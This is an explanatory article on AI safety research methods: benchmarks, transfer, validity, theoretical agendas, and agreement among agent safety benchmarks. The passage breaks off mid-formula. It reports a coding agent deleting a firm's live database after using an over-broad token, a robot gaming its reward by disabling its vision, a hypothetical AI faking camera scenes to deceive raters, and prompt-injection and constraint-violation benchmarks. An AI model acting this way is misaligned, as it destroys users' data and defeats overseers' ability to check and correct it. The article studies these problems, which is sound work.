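# Safety results in machine learning: transfer beyond a single benchmark and the search for general principles

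## What is the difference between solving a problem instance and finding a general principle?

In machine learning, a program acquires its behaviour from data or from trial and error, instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Safe learning means training or running such a system so that it avoids specified harms, both while it learns and afterwards. Research on it is mostly experimental. A team picks a setting in which a system does something harmful, changes how the system learns or runs, and counts how often the harm still occurs. A lower count shows that the change worked in that setting, but not whether it would work in another.

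*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a standard example. An agent, a program that chooses actions, controls a robot and learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, a method called reinforcement learning. It earns reward for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and the robot will probably knock it over because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. Such damage is usually called a negative side effect.

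The robot, the room and the vase are a problem instance, which is one concrete task, environment or dataset on which researchers study a safety failure. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models or methods. Fifty rooms with fragile objects in different places, scored by the number of breakages, would be a benchmark for side effects. A method is something a developer does to the system, such as subtracting points for a broken vase.

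Penalising the robot for breaking the vase solves the instance. But the robot could also short an electrical socket or damage a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer could identify and penalise every possible disruption. A general principle is a claim about why a method works that predicts results on instances that weren't used to form it. One candidate is that agents do lasting damage because their reward ignores whether a change can be undone, so a penalty for irreversible changes will prevent the damage. This can be tested in a room without a vase, where the same penalty should protect the wall. Unlike a rule about vases, the claim also implies where the method should fail. The penalty should do little to prevent damage that is repairable but expensive to fix, and it should interfere with jobs like demolition, which consist of irreversible change.

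A penalty can be stated in general terms and still fail in many situations. One formula that Amodei and colleagues considered penalises the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state of the environment and its initial state. It is not tied to any particular object, such as a vase, and applies wherever someone can define a distance. However, an agent with this penalty would resist every change, including natural ones and those that other people make. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing fixes this, but doing nothing is not always safe, since a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box could cause harm. A third proposal penalises the agent's influence over its environment, measured as the information that its possible actions carry about future states. This measure can understate large effects, because a button that cuts the power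 to a million houses counts for at most one bit.

### How the field came to work on instances

Working on fixed test problems is older than safety research. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to disappointment with grand promises. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a large part of a visual system over one summer. DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded much of this work, later had trouble telling whether any of it had made progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, which combined a concrete learning problem, public data for building models, and scoring on data competitors had not seen. Modern benchmarks of this type add a public leaderboard. The framework gave funders a score they could compare from year to year, but that score measures performance on only one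 dataset and one learning problem.

Safety posed a particular difficulty because nobody had defined it for learning systems in general. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, observed that engineers usually investigate safety one application at a time. For a chemical plant, for example, they set a minimum thickness for the vessels and remove flammable materials. Later that year, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, wrote that existing notions of safety for machine learning were either of the "I know it when I see it" variety or tied to an application. They knew of no precise definition that applied across applications, so they took one from the engineering literature, defining safety as the minimisation of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms.

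In that definition, a harm is an unwanted outcome whose severity in human terms passes some threshold, so a badly compressed video does not count. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty means that the probabilities are unknown but could in principle be learned. For the robot, risk covers breakages in rooms like those in its training data, and uncertainty covers rooms of kinds missing from that data. Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that ordinary training, which minimises average error over a sample, deals with risk but not uncertainty. Because their definition of safety includes uncertainty, it covers behaviour in unfamiliar settings.

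The definition applies everywhere, but it doesn't specify an experiment to run. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was more practical and named four problems besides side effects. Reward hacking is scoring well through a loophole, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its vision. Scalable oversight concerns goals that take too many resources to check often. Safe exploration means learning without disastrous trials, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift concerns how systems behave in conditions unlike those they were trained in.

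Amodei and colleagues proposed testing methods for avoiding side effects first in a toy environment and then in real ones. The toy environment would have a simple goal and many vases, with a new random obstacle course in every episode so that the agent could not overfit to the quirks of one layout. They ultimately wanted a method to show "successful transfer to totally new applications". They treated side effects as a common problem because knocking over furniture is bad for both a painting robot and a cleaning robot.

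A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned problems of this kind into small environments that anyone could download. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, hoped to do for safety what standard datasets had done for image recognition. Each environment is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time. The suite covers eight problems, including side effects, reward gaming, safe exploration and distributional shift.

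In the side-effects environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent receives 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step. The short route pushes the box down into a position from which the agent cannot move it back, while a longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent can still return it. The reward does not depend on where the box ends up. A separate performance function, which the agent never observes, adds a penalty of 5 points for leaving the box against a continuous wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner. Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow, two well-known reinforcement learning algorithms at the time, on the visible reward. Both learned to collect high reward without regard to whether the box could be moved back. This failure was expected because neither algorithm had a mechanism for avoiding irreversible side effects.

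A developer could easily make an agent pass a test environment by copying the hidden penalty into the visible reward. Leike and colleagues wrote that agents that "overfit" to the suite, for example by training on the hidden performance function, "would not constitute progress". They described the environments as instances of more general problem classes and asked for solutions that generalise, such as a bias towards reversible actions, or human feedback given outside the test environment. They also acknowledged that each performance function was made for its own environment and need not carry over to other instances of the same problem.

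They also claimed little for success on the suite. An algorithm that misbehaves in a simple grid is unlikely to be safe in a complicated world, so failure is much more informative than success, which cannot prove that an algorithm has no problems. Later suites used richer worlds. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes several, including Safety Gym, in which simulated robots steer towards a goal around unsafe areas. Later work on side effects also moved to richer worlds.

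### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer means that a result found in one setting holds in another. Suppose an agent penalized for irreversible changes now handles the box correctly. Researchers might then make four different claims about it, each of which needs its own evidence.

The mildest claim is that a result holds for new items of the same benchmark, for instance fresh layouts from the same generator. Ordinary statistics covers this case. If f is the model, ℓ the scoring rule and n the number of test items, the measured error is (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is an item and yᵢ its correct answer. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this average can be read as an estimate of the error on unseen items if the test items are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. These conditions can fail in practice. When researchers rebuilt the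 test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by imitating the original collection procedure, models did 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures, though their ranking stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were collected.

Transfer to another benchmark for the same failure is a larger step. For example, the agent might move from the grid to a simulated kitchen, where it can break glasses instead of getting a box stuck. Evidence for this transfer has to come from the other benchmark, because no number of extra layouts from the original generator would help establish it.

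A result may also fail to carry over to another model or scale while the test stays exactly as it was. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write the effect of a change as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ].

Here ψ is the training recipe (architecture, data and so on), a is the change, y is the outcome measured and ∅ stands for leaving the recipe alone. The effect is the difference between the expected outcomes with and without the change, under one particular recipe. A change that halves the damage under a small network's recipe has an unknown effect under a large language model's recipe. Extrapolation sometimes works. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. They also cite several works in which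 such predictions held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. Experiments on small models cannot show which case applies, so researchers have to test the change at the larger scale.

Several things change at once when a system is deployed on real work. Coding agents now provide an everyday version of the broken vase example. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) warns that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data, and it describes safety training to prevent this. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental firms, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026). Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* (2026) reports that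 the agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy meant for testing. It ran into a credentials problem and used an access token with far broader permissions than its intended purpose required. One command deleted both the data and the backups because they were on the same storage volume. With separate backups, the deletion would have been largely reversible. Whether it could be undone therefore depended on how the backups were stored, which a test of the agent alone could easily omit.

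Much of the trouble in these cases comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it later receives. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to clean factory floors with harsh materials and then does harm with them in an office. The shift can be very small. In another of the gridworlds, the agent crosses a lake of lava by a bridge, and the test map differs from the training map only in that the bridge is one cell higher or lower. A quick crossing earns a positive total reward, but on the test map Leike and colleagues measured average totals of −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. The agents ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. Changing the model differs from distribution shift because the data can stay identical while the learner changes.

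### Internal, external and construct validity

Machine learning researchers have begun to borrow social scientists' terms for describing how a study can mislead. One is internal validity, the degree to which a study shows that the change being tested caused the result. A team might compare this year's agent, which is penalized for irreversible changes, with last year's, which is not. The new agent may break fewer things because its training data also improved. Training two agents that differ only in the penalty would rule out that explanation.

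External validity is the degree to which a study's conclusion holds outside that study. If a penalty is shown to prevent breakage in a small model but does nothing in a large one, the result is internally valid but has poor external validity. All four kinds of transfer raise questions of external validity.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. A "side effects" benchmark that checked only for boxes in corners would give a perfect score to an agent that smashed every vase. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note that problems from an exam that forbids calculators use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so good scores on them would not predict performance on larger numbers. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the benchmark articles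 presented evidence of construct validity. Most articles defined the property being measured, but in 47.8% of those cases the definition was contested, as with "harmlessness".

Poor construct validity makes failed transfer hard to interpret. If the penalty for irreversible changes works on one side-effects benchmark and fails on another, the method may be narrow, or the two benchmarks may measure different things under the same name. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a check from measurement theory that helps to distinguish these explanations. Scores on tests of the same property should correlate across models, and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other properties.

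## Why look for general principles instead of fixing failures one at a time?

When a method prevents damage on one side-effects benchmark and fails on another, researchers can repair the failing case or ask why the method worked in the first place. The argument for asking why runs roughly as follows:

1. Separate findings about separate failures do not combine by themselves into an understanding of the system.
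2. Contests between finished methods show which one scores best, but not why.
3. Nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance, and future systems may fail in ways that no present benchmark contains.
4. Only a claim about why a method works has any bearing on situations that nobody has tested.
5. Researchers should therefore look for such claims, even if they fix fewer failures in the meantime.

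The complaints about separate findings and about contests are older than AI safety. They come from psychology and from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and scheduling problems.

### Findings that do not add up

In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell (1973) admired the experiments presented at a symposium but worried that their results would not fit together. In a few minutes, he had listed 59 psychological phenomena, such as optical illusions and people's tendency to remember the end of a list best. Each had led to at least one follow-up study. He also listed 24 either-or questions, such as nature versus nurture, that drove much of the experimental work. Thirty more years at this rate would produce about a hundred more phenomena and forty more such questions, and he could not see how a science of the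 mind would come out of them.

In one of Newell's examples, people hear a different series of items in each ear at the same time. They find it easier to report one ear's series and then the other's than to report the items pair by pair as they arrived. In 1958 Donald Broadbent explained this by the time it takes to switch between channels. Hundreds of papers followed, and in 1972 an article in *Science* attributed the effect to the decay of short-term memory instead. Newell was confident that this article would not settle the matter either.

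Allen Newell thought researchers kept only a rough conclusion from each experiment, so nobody could tell whether two studies were comparable. People can also do the same task in different ways, which led him to the rule "Never average over methods". For example, if everyone in a memory experiment learns an item all at once but at different times, the averaged learning curve rises smoothly and wrongly suggests that each person learned gradually.

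The same problem arises with trained agents. Two agents may both avoid pushing the box into a corner, one because it learned to prefer moves it can undo and the other because it learned to go sideways on that particular map. Their success rates will be the same on that map and differ only when the map changes.

Newell exempted artificial intelligence, his other field, from his complaint. He saw "the ingredients of accumulation" there because new programs kept appearing that did everything their predecessors did and more. Developers who fix failures one at a time can make a similar case for safety. If they keep the old tests and rerun them on every new version, the fixes accumulate in one system. So the premise about separate findings is strongest for scattered studies that each use their own model and environment, and whose fixes nobody combines. It is weaker for a company that maintains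 one product, provided that new fixes don't undo old ones.

Newell also wanted the experiments to continue, and hoped that the number of known phenomena would double in ten years, but he wanted researchers to take on larger units of work. They could build complete models of how people do a task, or study one complex task, such as chess, until they understood all of it. He gave a partial example, a thesis on how people multiply numbers like 17 and 638 in their heads. Its author measured the time for each mental step in separate small experiments and then put those values into a model of the whole calculation, so an error in any of them could make the prediction wrong. Newell also suggested building a single program that performs many experimental tasks. Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts that he spent much of his later career on this idea, with a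 general problem-solving system called SOAR.

### Contests without explanations

*Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) contains a related complaint about research on algorithms for hard search problems. A researcher typically tested a new algorithm against existing ones on standard problems and published if it won. The winning program contained every clever device the researcher could think of, so readers could rarely tell which one had made the difference. Hooker compared this to practicing structural engineering only by holding competitions between entire bridges.

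His alternative was the controlled experiment, and his main example was the satisfiability problem. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes every formula in a list true. Many programs pick a variable, try it as true and then as false, and simplify the remaining formulas each time. The rule for picking the variable seemed to be a key to their success. Hooker described a study that put different rules into otherwise plain programs and tested two explanations of why some rules are better:

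- Good rules create subproblems that are likely to have a solution. Two mathematical models based on this idea predicted which rules would do best, and the experiments soundly refuted them.
- Good rules simplify the remaining problem as much as possible. A model based on this idea made predictions that agreed with the experiments.

The study ruled out one explanation and supported another, which no speed comparison between finished programs had done. By the usual standard it had contributed nothing, because its best running times were slower than some already published.

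Hooker also described a bias in the test problems themselves. A problem usually first appears in a paper that introduces an algorithm, and that paper would probably not have been published if the algorithm had done badly on it. Once these problems become standard, algorithms with different strengths do badly on them and go unpublished. If safety papers follow the same pattern, the well-known benchmarks will over-represent failures that some existing method can reduce.

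Benchmarks still have uses. Hooker thought them suitable for development, where the aim is a finished product, but not for research. A team can also use a benchmark for a controlled experiment by running one method with and without a single component. Such experiments can be expensive, however. Hooker could assume that one person with a workstation would run many experiments at night, but a controlled comparison of training methods for large language models may require training a large model more than once.

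### Dangerous situations that nobody has listed

Random test problems can also be misleading. Several researchers had noticed that random satisfiability problems tend to be hard when the ratio of formulas to variables is near a critical value. In many experiments nearly every problem at that ratio was hard, so the ratio alone seemed to determine difficulty. But practical problems with the same ratio varied widely in difficulty. Hooker attributed this to structures in practical problems that random generation almost never produces.

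Rare failures may do the most harm. If a system does something catastrophic on a fraction p of its inputs, the chance that testers see no catastrophe in n independently drawn inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million and 10,000 tests, that chance is about 99%. If the system then handles a hundred million requests of the same kind, it will do something catastrophic on about a hundred of them. More tests would help only if their inputs resembled those the system will later receive.

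*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) used stop signs to illustrate how varied the cases a system faces can be. A sign can be tilted or partly hidden, and a driver should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down or one printed on a shirt. The paper reported that even petabytes of driving data had not by then made vehicles reliable in such cases. It also noted that developers train and test learning systems on specific cases, which limits how much of a system's behaviour the tests can cover.

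The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to estimate a model's rate of catastrophe without waiting to observe one. It plans to build an estimator that works from the model's internal structure, and then train the model until the estimated rate is acceptably small. ARC conjectures that every type of network has a structural estimator at least as accurate as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. For multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, it has an algorithm that uses the network's weights to estimate an average over random inputs. However, a trained language model is not a random network, and its dangerous inputs are unlikely to look like random noise.

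Paul Christiano suggested a way to work without a list of situations. In *My research methodology* (2021), he set out to find a training method that avoids "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He would reject a method if he could tell a plausible story in which it produced such an AI, or a system too expensive to compete with unsafe ones, without needing to know how likely the story was. Finding one such story is often easier than describing how an algorithm behaves in practice, so he expected to go through ideas much faster than an experimenter could.

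In the simplest of Christiano's three examples, an AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks plans that they would rate highly. This could fail if the AI understands the world better than its raters. It could find a plan that gains influence in ways they cannot see, then uses that influence to show the cameras convincing fake scenes. The AI would prefer this plan because the fake scenes can look better than any real outcome.

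Giving the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed may not solve the problem. Christiano argued that the AI's model of the world comes out of an enormous search, which may be impossible to divide into pieces small enough for assistants to check. The AI would then still have information about events outside the cameras' view that the raters and assistants could not get.

The next repair, imitative generalization, searches only among models of the world that people can understand. Christiano imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads its predictions off the simulation. Adding the facts people care about would complicate this model without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. He then found this example contradictory, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that computer. But the original difficulty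 returned with a coarser model built from unfamiliar concepts, and he went back to improving or replacing the method.

In all three examples, the AI knows something about the world that human evaluation misses. Individual stories can lead to a general principle when they share a pattern like this. When several stories accumulate and no new algorithm is in sight, Christiano tries to combine them into one account of why the problem might be impossible, which he would also count as a kind of success. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50%.

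This approach depends heavily on what counts as "plausible". In the discussion below the post, the researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano knew that a story was good enough to justify abandoning an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treated a story as plausible until something proved it implausible. With such a low standard for plausibility, an algorithm that survived would deserve attention, but he might also discard algorithms that would have worked well in practice.

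Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) focuses more on future systems. It seeks a mathematical theory of agents in general, including humans and kinds of AI that do not yet exist. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and acts to maximise its expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and much of the agenda tries to repair its defects.

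One defect concerns traps, Kosoy's term for moves that an agent cannot undo. Suppose that in one environment, action A leads permanently to a bad state and action B to a good one, while in another the reverse is true. An agent that can find out which environment it is in only by acting has no strategy that guarantees a good result in both. This reasoning applies to a box in a corner and to a deleted database, because it depends only on the structure of the choice. The agent therefore has to get information about irreversible harm from somewhere other than its own trials.

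Kosoy wants theory mainly because measurements on present systems do not show how far their results extend. In an interview with Will Petillo, she described a trend line that looks reliable until the system passes into a different regime, as water does when it freezes. Developers might also switch to new algorithms to which the old trend never applied. The usual practice is to adjust a system until a problem disappears, which she called a "bandaid method". She expects that eventually people will either fail to notice a problem in time or notice it and have no idea how to fix it.

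### The case for concrete problems and measurement

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that rare events cause much of the danger, but they propose better tests as the remedy. They divide safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that represent and safely pursue human values) and the wider hazards of deployment, such as cyberattacks. For robustness, they want benchmarks with new and extreme conditions, including some that are hard for people. They prefer "wild" shifts in the data, which cause large drops in accuracy, to mild ones. They also suggest interactive environments in which random shocks permanently change the course of events.

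Much research on adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes, assumed that an attacker could change an image only very slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that someone evading a copyright detector can simply rotate the image. They thought simplified problems helped research but warned against concentrating too heavily on one of them. A researcher who follows this advice tests a defence against many different attacks, which gives some evidence of how it will handle new ones, even without a theory of why it works.

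A more confrontational version of this position is named after the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computation have tended to beat methods built on human insight. Its proponents say that researchers have chosen safety problems using intuitive arguments that predict measured results badly. For example, a researcher might argue from first principles that adversarial robustness will improve as models become more capable, or that it will not. When the proponents measured dozens of open language models, scores on some robustness benchmarks closely followed general capability and scores on others did not, so neither argument was right for all the benchmarks.

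The proponents conclude that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark should measure how closely its scores follow general capability, and that safety researchers should then concentrate on the problems that more capable models will not solve anyway. This conclusion concerns which failures deserve attention and leaves open how to fix them. The proponents criticize only multi-step verbal arguments that claim to establish facts about deep learning, the training of large neural networks. They credit early conceptual work with useful ideas such as corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction.

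In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and documented technical, epistemic and sociotechnical shortcomings. They recommend mapping what tests can and cannot measure, adopting risk-management principles from engineering, and using measurement theory to connect scores with the world. They still support measurement, but their advice applies to benchmarks in general and would be hard to arrive at by correcting one benchmark at a time.

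### How each side can answer the other

Advocates of measurement can reply that theorists need measurement. An argument can convince experts and still be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Alfred Kempe's peer-reviewed proof of the four-colour theorem stood for years before anyone found the flaw. Christiano hoped for convincing arguments and some years in which people tried and failed to describe how a method could fail, but he did not expect a proof of safety. He also wrote that theory might show that a safe method needs at most a bounded multiple of the resources an unsafe one needs, while experiments would have to show whether that multiple is 1.01 or 101. He gave about even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work mattered.

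Kosoy made a similar concession about deep learning, telling Petillo that nobody had a good theory of why it works and that researchers had found many of its important details by trial and error. Her theory could still prove useful if it led to a different kind of AI, if someone eventually explained deep learning, or if researchers could reason by analogy from simple algorithms to complicated ones. These are all future possibilities, so they don't help a developer whose model is misbehaving today.

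The theorists' best answer is that a poor record of predicting benchmark results does not count against an argument that makes no such prediction. Christiano thought something like his camera-hacking story would probably happen eventually, though he was far from certain and said it might take a long time. But he needed only a plausible story to reject a training method, and average scores on existing models do not make this one implausible. The answer is less convincing on how to decide which stories are plausible, because that decision rests on the same kind of intuition that the bitter-lesson argument is directed against. In defence, Christiano argued that a method that fails for simple, idealised reasoning will probably also fail for the messier reasoning of a real network.

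Theorists can also point to a weakness that proponents of the bitter-lesson argument acknowledge, which is that trends measured on weaker models may not hold for stronger ones. Scores on a well-known truthfulness test appeared to correlate with capability less strongly among weaker models than they did later. A laboratory that set its priorities by the early measurements would have classed truthfulness as a problem that scale does not solve. Kosoy warned about this kind of change in a trend, and the early measurements alone gave no reason to expect it.

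Test results can tell us something about untested situations even without an explanation. A random sample supports conclusions about other items from the same source, and a defence that has withstood ten unrelated attacks is more likely to withstand an eleventh than a defence that has faced only one. An explanation becomes necessary when the new situation differs from the tested ones in a way that might matter, because someone then has to judge whether it does. The case for seeking general principles is therefore stronger for new kinds of system than for the next version of a familiar product.

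The conclusion about priorities also depends on how much time one thinks there is and whether one thinks people can recover from the failures they miss. A company can fix a chatbot's rude answers after users complain, but it can't fix a failure that removes its ability to make corrections. Theorists disagree here too. In the discussion of his post, Christiano wrote that he thought it much more likely than his critic did that improvised fixes would work until early AI systems had transformed the situation. When Kosoy spoke to Petillo, she thought dangerous AI was probably still decades away and saw that time as an opportunity to build the theory. Someone who expects much less time could accept all her criticisms of trial and error and still choose it, because the theory could arrive too late to help.

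### Finding regularities and testing them by prediction

An intermediate view is that researchers should look for regularities in how trained systems behave and judge them by whether they predict results nobody has yet collected. Hooker's satisfiability study already worked this way. Its two explanations sounded equally reasonable, and neither was backed by a theorem about which rule would perform best. The experiments could distinguish between them because each explanation had implied in advance which rules would do well.

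*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) defends a version of this view for neural networks. It argues that a theory is emerging which describes important statistics of a network's training, internal representations and performance. The paper calls this theory "learning mechanics" and says its calculations from first principles should "closely predict empirics". It compares this work to physics, and compares mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the parts of individual networks function, to biology. If the paper is right, Kosoy's complaint that deep learning has no good theory will gradually become less valid. However, a theory that predicts how well a network performs may not predict whether it does harm.

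The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) connects the idea to safety more directly. Its research agenda *Learning Theory* is about how the course of training and the built-in tendencies of learning algorithms determine what a model does in new settings. A model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely when the inputs change or an adversary writes the worst possible prompt. AISI wants researchers to measure the factors responsible and then use them to control how models behave. For the agent that moves boxes, researchers would find out which features of its training make it prefer reversible moves, then vary those features and predict how much damage the agent will do in a kitchen it has never seen.

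Most of the people in the dispute accept some of this. Kosoy argues that theory and experiment together can support extrapolation even when the theory alone cannot produce numbers. She named singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn, as an area that already combines the two. The bitter-lesson proponents made a testable forecast from their own data. They expected scores for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to become more closely tied to capability, as truthfulness scores had.

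Kosoy's objection about sudden changes still applies, because a regularity can predict a hundred results correctly and then stop holding. For example, some forecasts of large models' performance from much smaller ones worked only while the mix of training data stayed the same. A regularity is safer to use when researchers know what it depends on, because they can check whether that condition still holds before relying on the next prediction. In Hooker's example, the explanation that survived was based on how much a rule simplifies the remaining problem, which researchers can measure directly on a new kind of problem. Safety researchers would need a comparable quantity for harm that they could measure before the harm occurs.

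## Do safety benchmarks agree about which models are safer?

A general finding about harm is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. One way to check those measurements is to run the same models on several safety benchmarks and compare the rankings. A company choosing a model can use any of the benchmarks if the rankings agree. If they differ, the choice of benchmark partly determines which model counts as safer, and it may also determine which training method appears to work.

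### Kendall's W

Suppose three benchmarks rank four models from safest (1) to least safe (4):

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Benchmark 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Benchmark 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of ranks | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

Kendall's W measures the agreement among any number of rankings, using the sum of each model's ranks. With perfect agreement, the sums in this example would be 3, 6, 9 and 12. When rankings conflict, a model's good and bad ranks offset each other and the sums stay close to their mean, which is 7.5 here. For m rankings of n models,

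W = 12S / [m²n(n² − 1)],

where S adds up the squared differences between the models' sums and the mean. In the example S = 0.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 5, so W = 60/540, or 0.11.

W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same sum. Random rankings do not average 0, however. They average 1/m, which is 1/3 for three benchmarks and 1/4 for four. This follows from a link between W and the average Spearman correlation r̄ over all pairs of rankings, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite orders:

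r̄ = (mW − 1) / (m − 1).

Random rankings have an average correlation of 0, so the formula gives W = 1/m, or 1/3 for three benchmarks. The W of 0.11 in the example is therefore lower than expected by chance. It corresponds to an average correlation of −1/3, but the pairs differ widely. Benchmarks 1 and 2 agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.6, while benchmarks 1 and 3 rank the models in exactly opposite order. A low W shows that the rankings do not agree as a group, but researchers need the correlation for each pair to see which benchmarks disagree.

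### Twelve models on four agent benchmarks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) applied W to twelve models that act through tools, using four benchmarks. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks, such as fraud. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other data that the agent reads. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target that it can meet by violating an ethical, legal or safety constraint.

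The table shows the percentage of unsafe results for five of the models.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench but tied for least safe on AgentDojo. Llama 4 Maverick was by far the least safe on InjecAgent, yet only Opus 4.6 did better on ODCV-Bench. Across all four benchmarks, Li and colleagues calculated a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94), which means that about 94% of random sets of rankings would agree at least this well. They concluded that the rankings agreed no more than random ones would.

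Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the four benchmarks cover three different risks. A model that refuses to commit fraud may not be good at ignoring instructions hidden in a web page. Li and colleagues similarly describe their result as consistent with benchmarks that measure independent dimensions of safety. A low W here is therefore evidence against a single overall ranking of safety, but it doesn't show that two tests of the same failure disagree.

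Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent could have shown that, and InjecAgent barely distinguished the models. Llama 4 Maverick did not complete AgentHarm because access to the model was limited, so W covers the other eleven. Ten of those eleven resisted every attack on InjecAgent, and an attack on Grok 4.20 succeeded in one of 50 cases. Because the ten models tied, InjecAgent gives no order among them to compare with another benchmark's ranking.

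W computed from the rounded scores in the published table is about 0.15, or 0.19 with the standard correction for ties. Without InjecAgent, W is still about 0.19, while chance would give 0.33 for three benchmarks. These values differ from the published 0.10 but lead to the same conclusion.

The samples were small as well. On AgentHarm, five models had two or three unsafe results out of 50, so one task could change their order. Such random error hides agreement that a longer test might reveal. With eleven models and four benchmarks, W must reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. That corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.28, so the study could have missed weak agreement. GPT-5.4 also judged all the models' AgentHarm answers, including its own, and tied for the best score.

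Most of the disagreement comes from AgentDojo. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the attacker's instructions in every AgentDojo case and in no InjecAgent case, although both benchmarks test the same kind of attack. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo scores to real vulnerability, arguing that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones. They point out that the results were similar in different parts of AgentDojo. But an error that affected every part equally, such as reading the security score in the wrong direction, would leave the results just as similar. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but reversing AgentDojo's order in the published table raises the tie-corrected W to about 0.56, which would be statistically significant agreement. An independent rerun of AgentDojo would be the most useful check on the study.

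Model rankings agreed closely across four domains of the AgentDojo benchmark. Li and colleagues compared the rankings from banking, Slack messaging, travel and office tasks using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. Tau ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. Without ties, 0.76 would mean that two rankings had 88% of model pairs in the same order. In a fifth domain, an extension of the office tasks, tau was only about 0.38, but just five models completed it.

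These domains share a type of attack and a way of scoring it, so the high values show that the ranking changes little when the subject matter changes. Tau between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench was −0.53, which was significant before correcting for the six pairs of benchmarks tested (p = 0.016) but not after.

### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison between benchmarks that claim to test the same thing, for chat models. It uses answers from 192 models to 5,255 items across eight benchmarks. None of these benchmarks overlaps with the four that Li and colleagues used.

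Item response theory comes from human testing. It estimates a test-taker's ability together with the properties of each question, so that a correct answer to a hard question can count differently from a correct answer to an easy one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treated each model as a test-taker and each prompt as a question, and counted the response that the benchmark rewards as correct. In their version, the probability that model m gives the rewarded response to item j is

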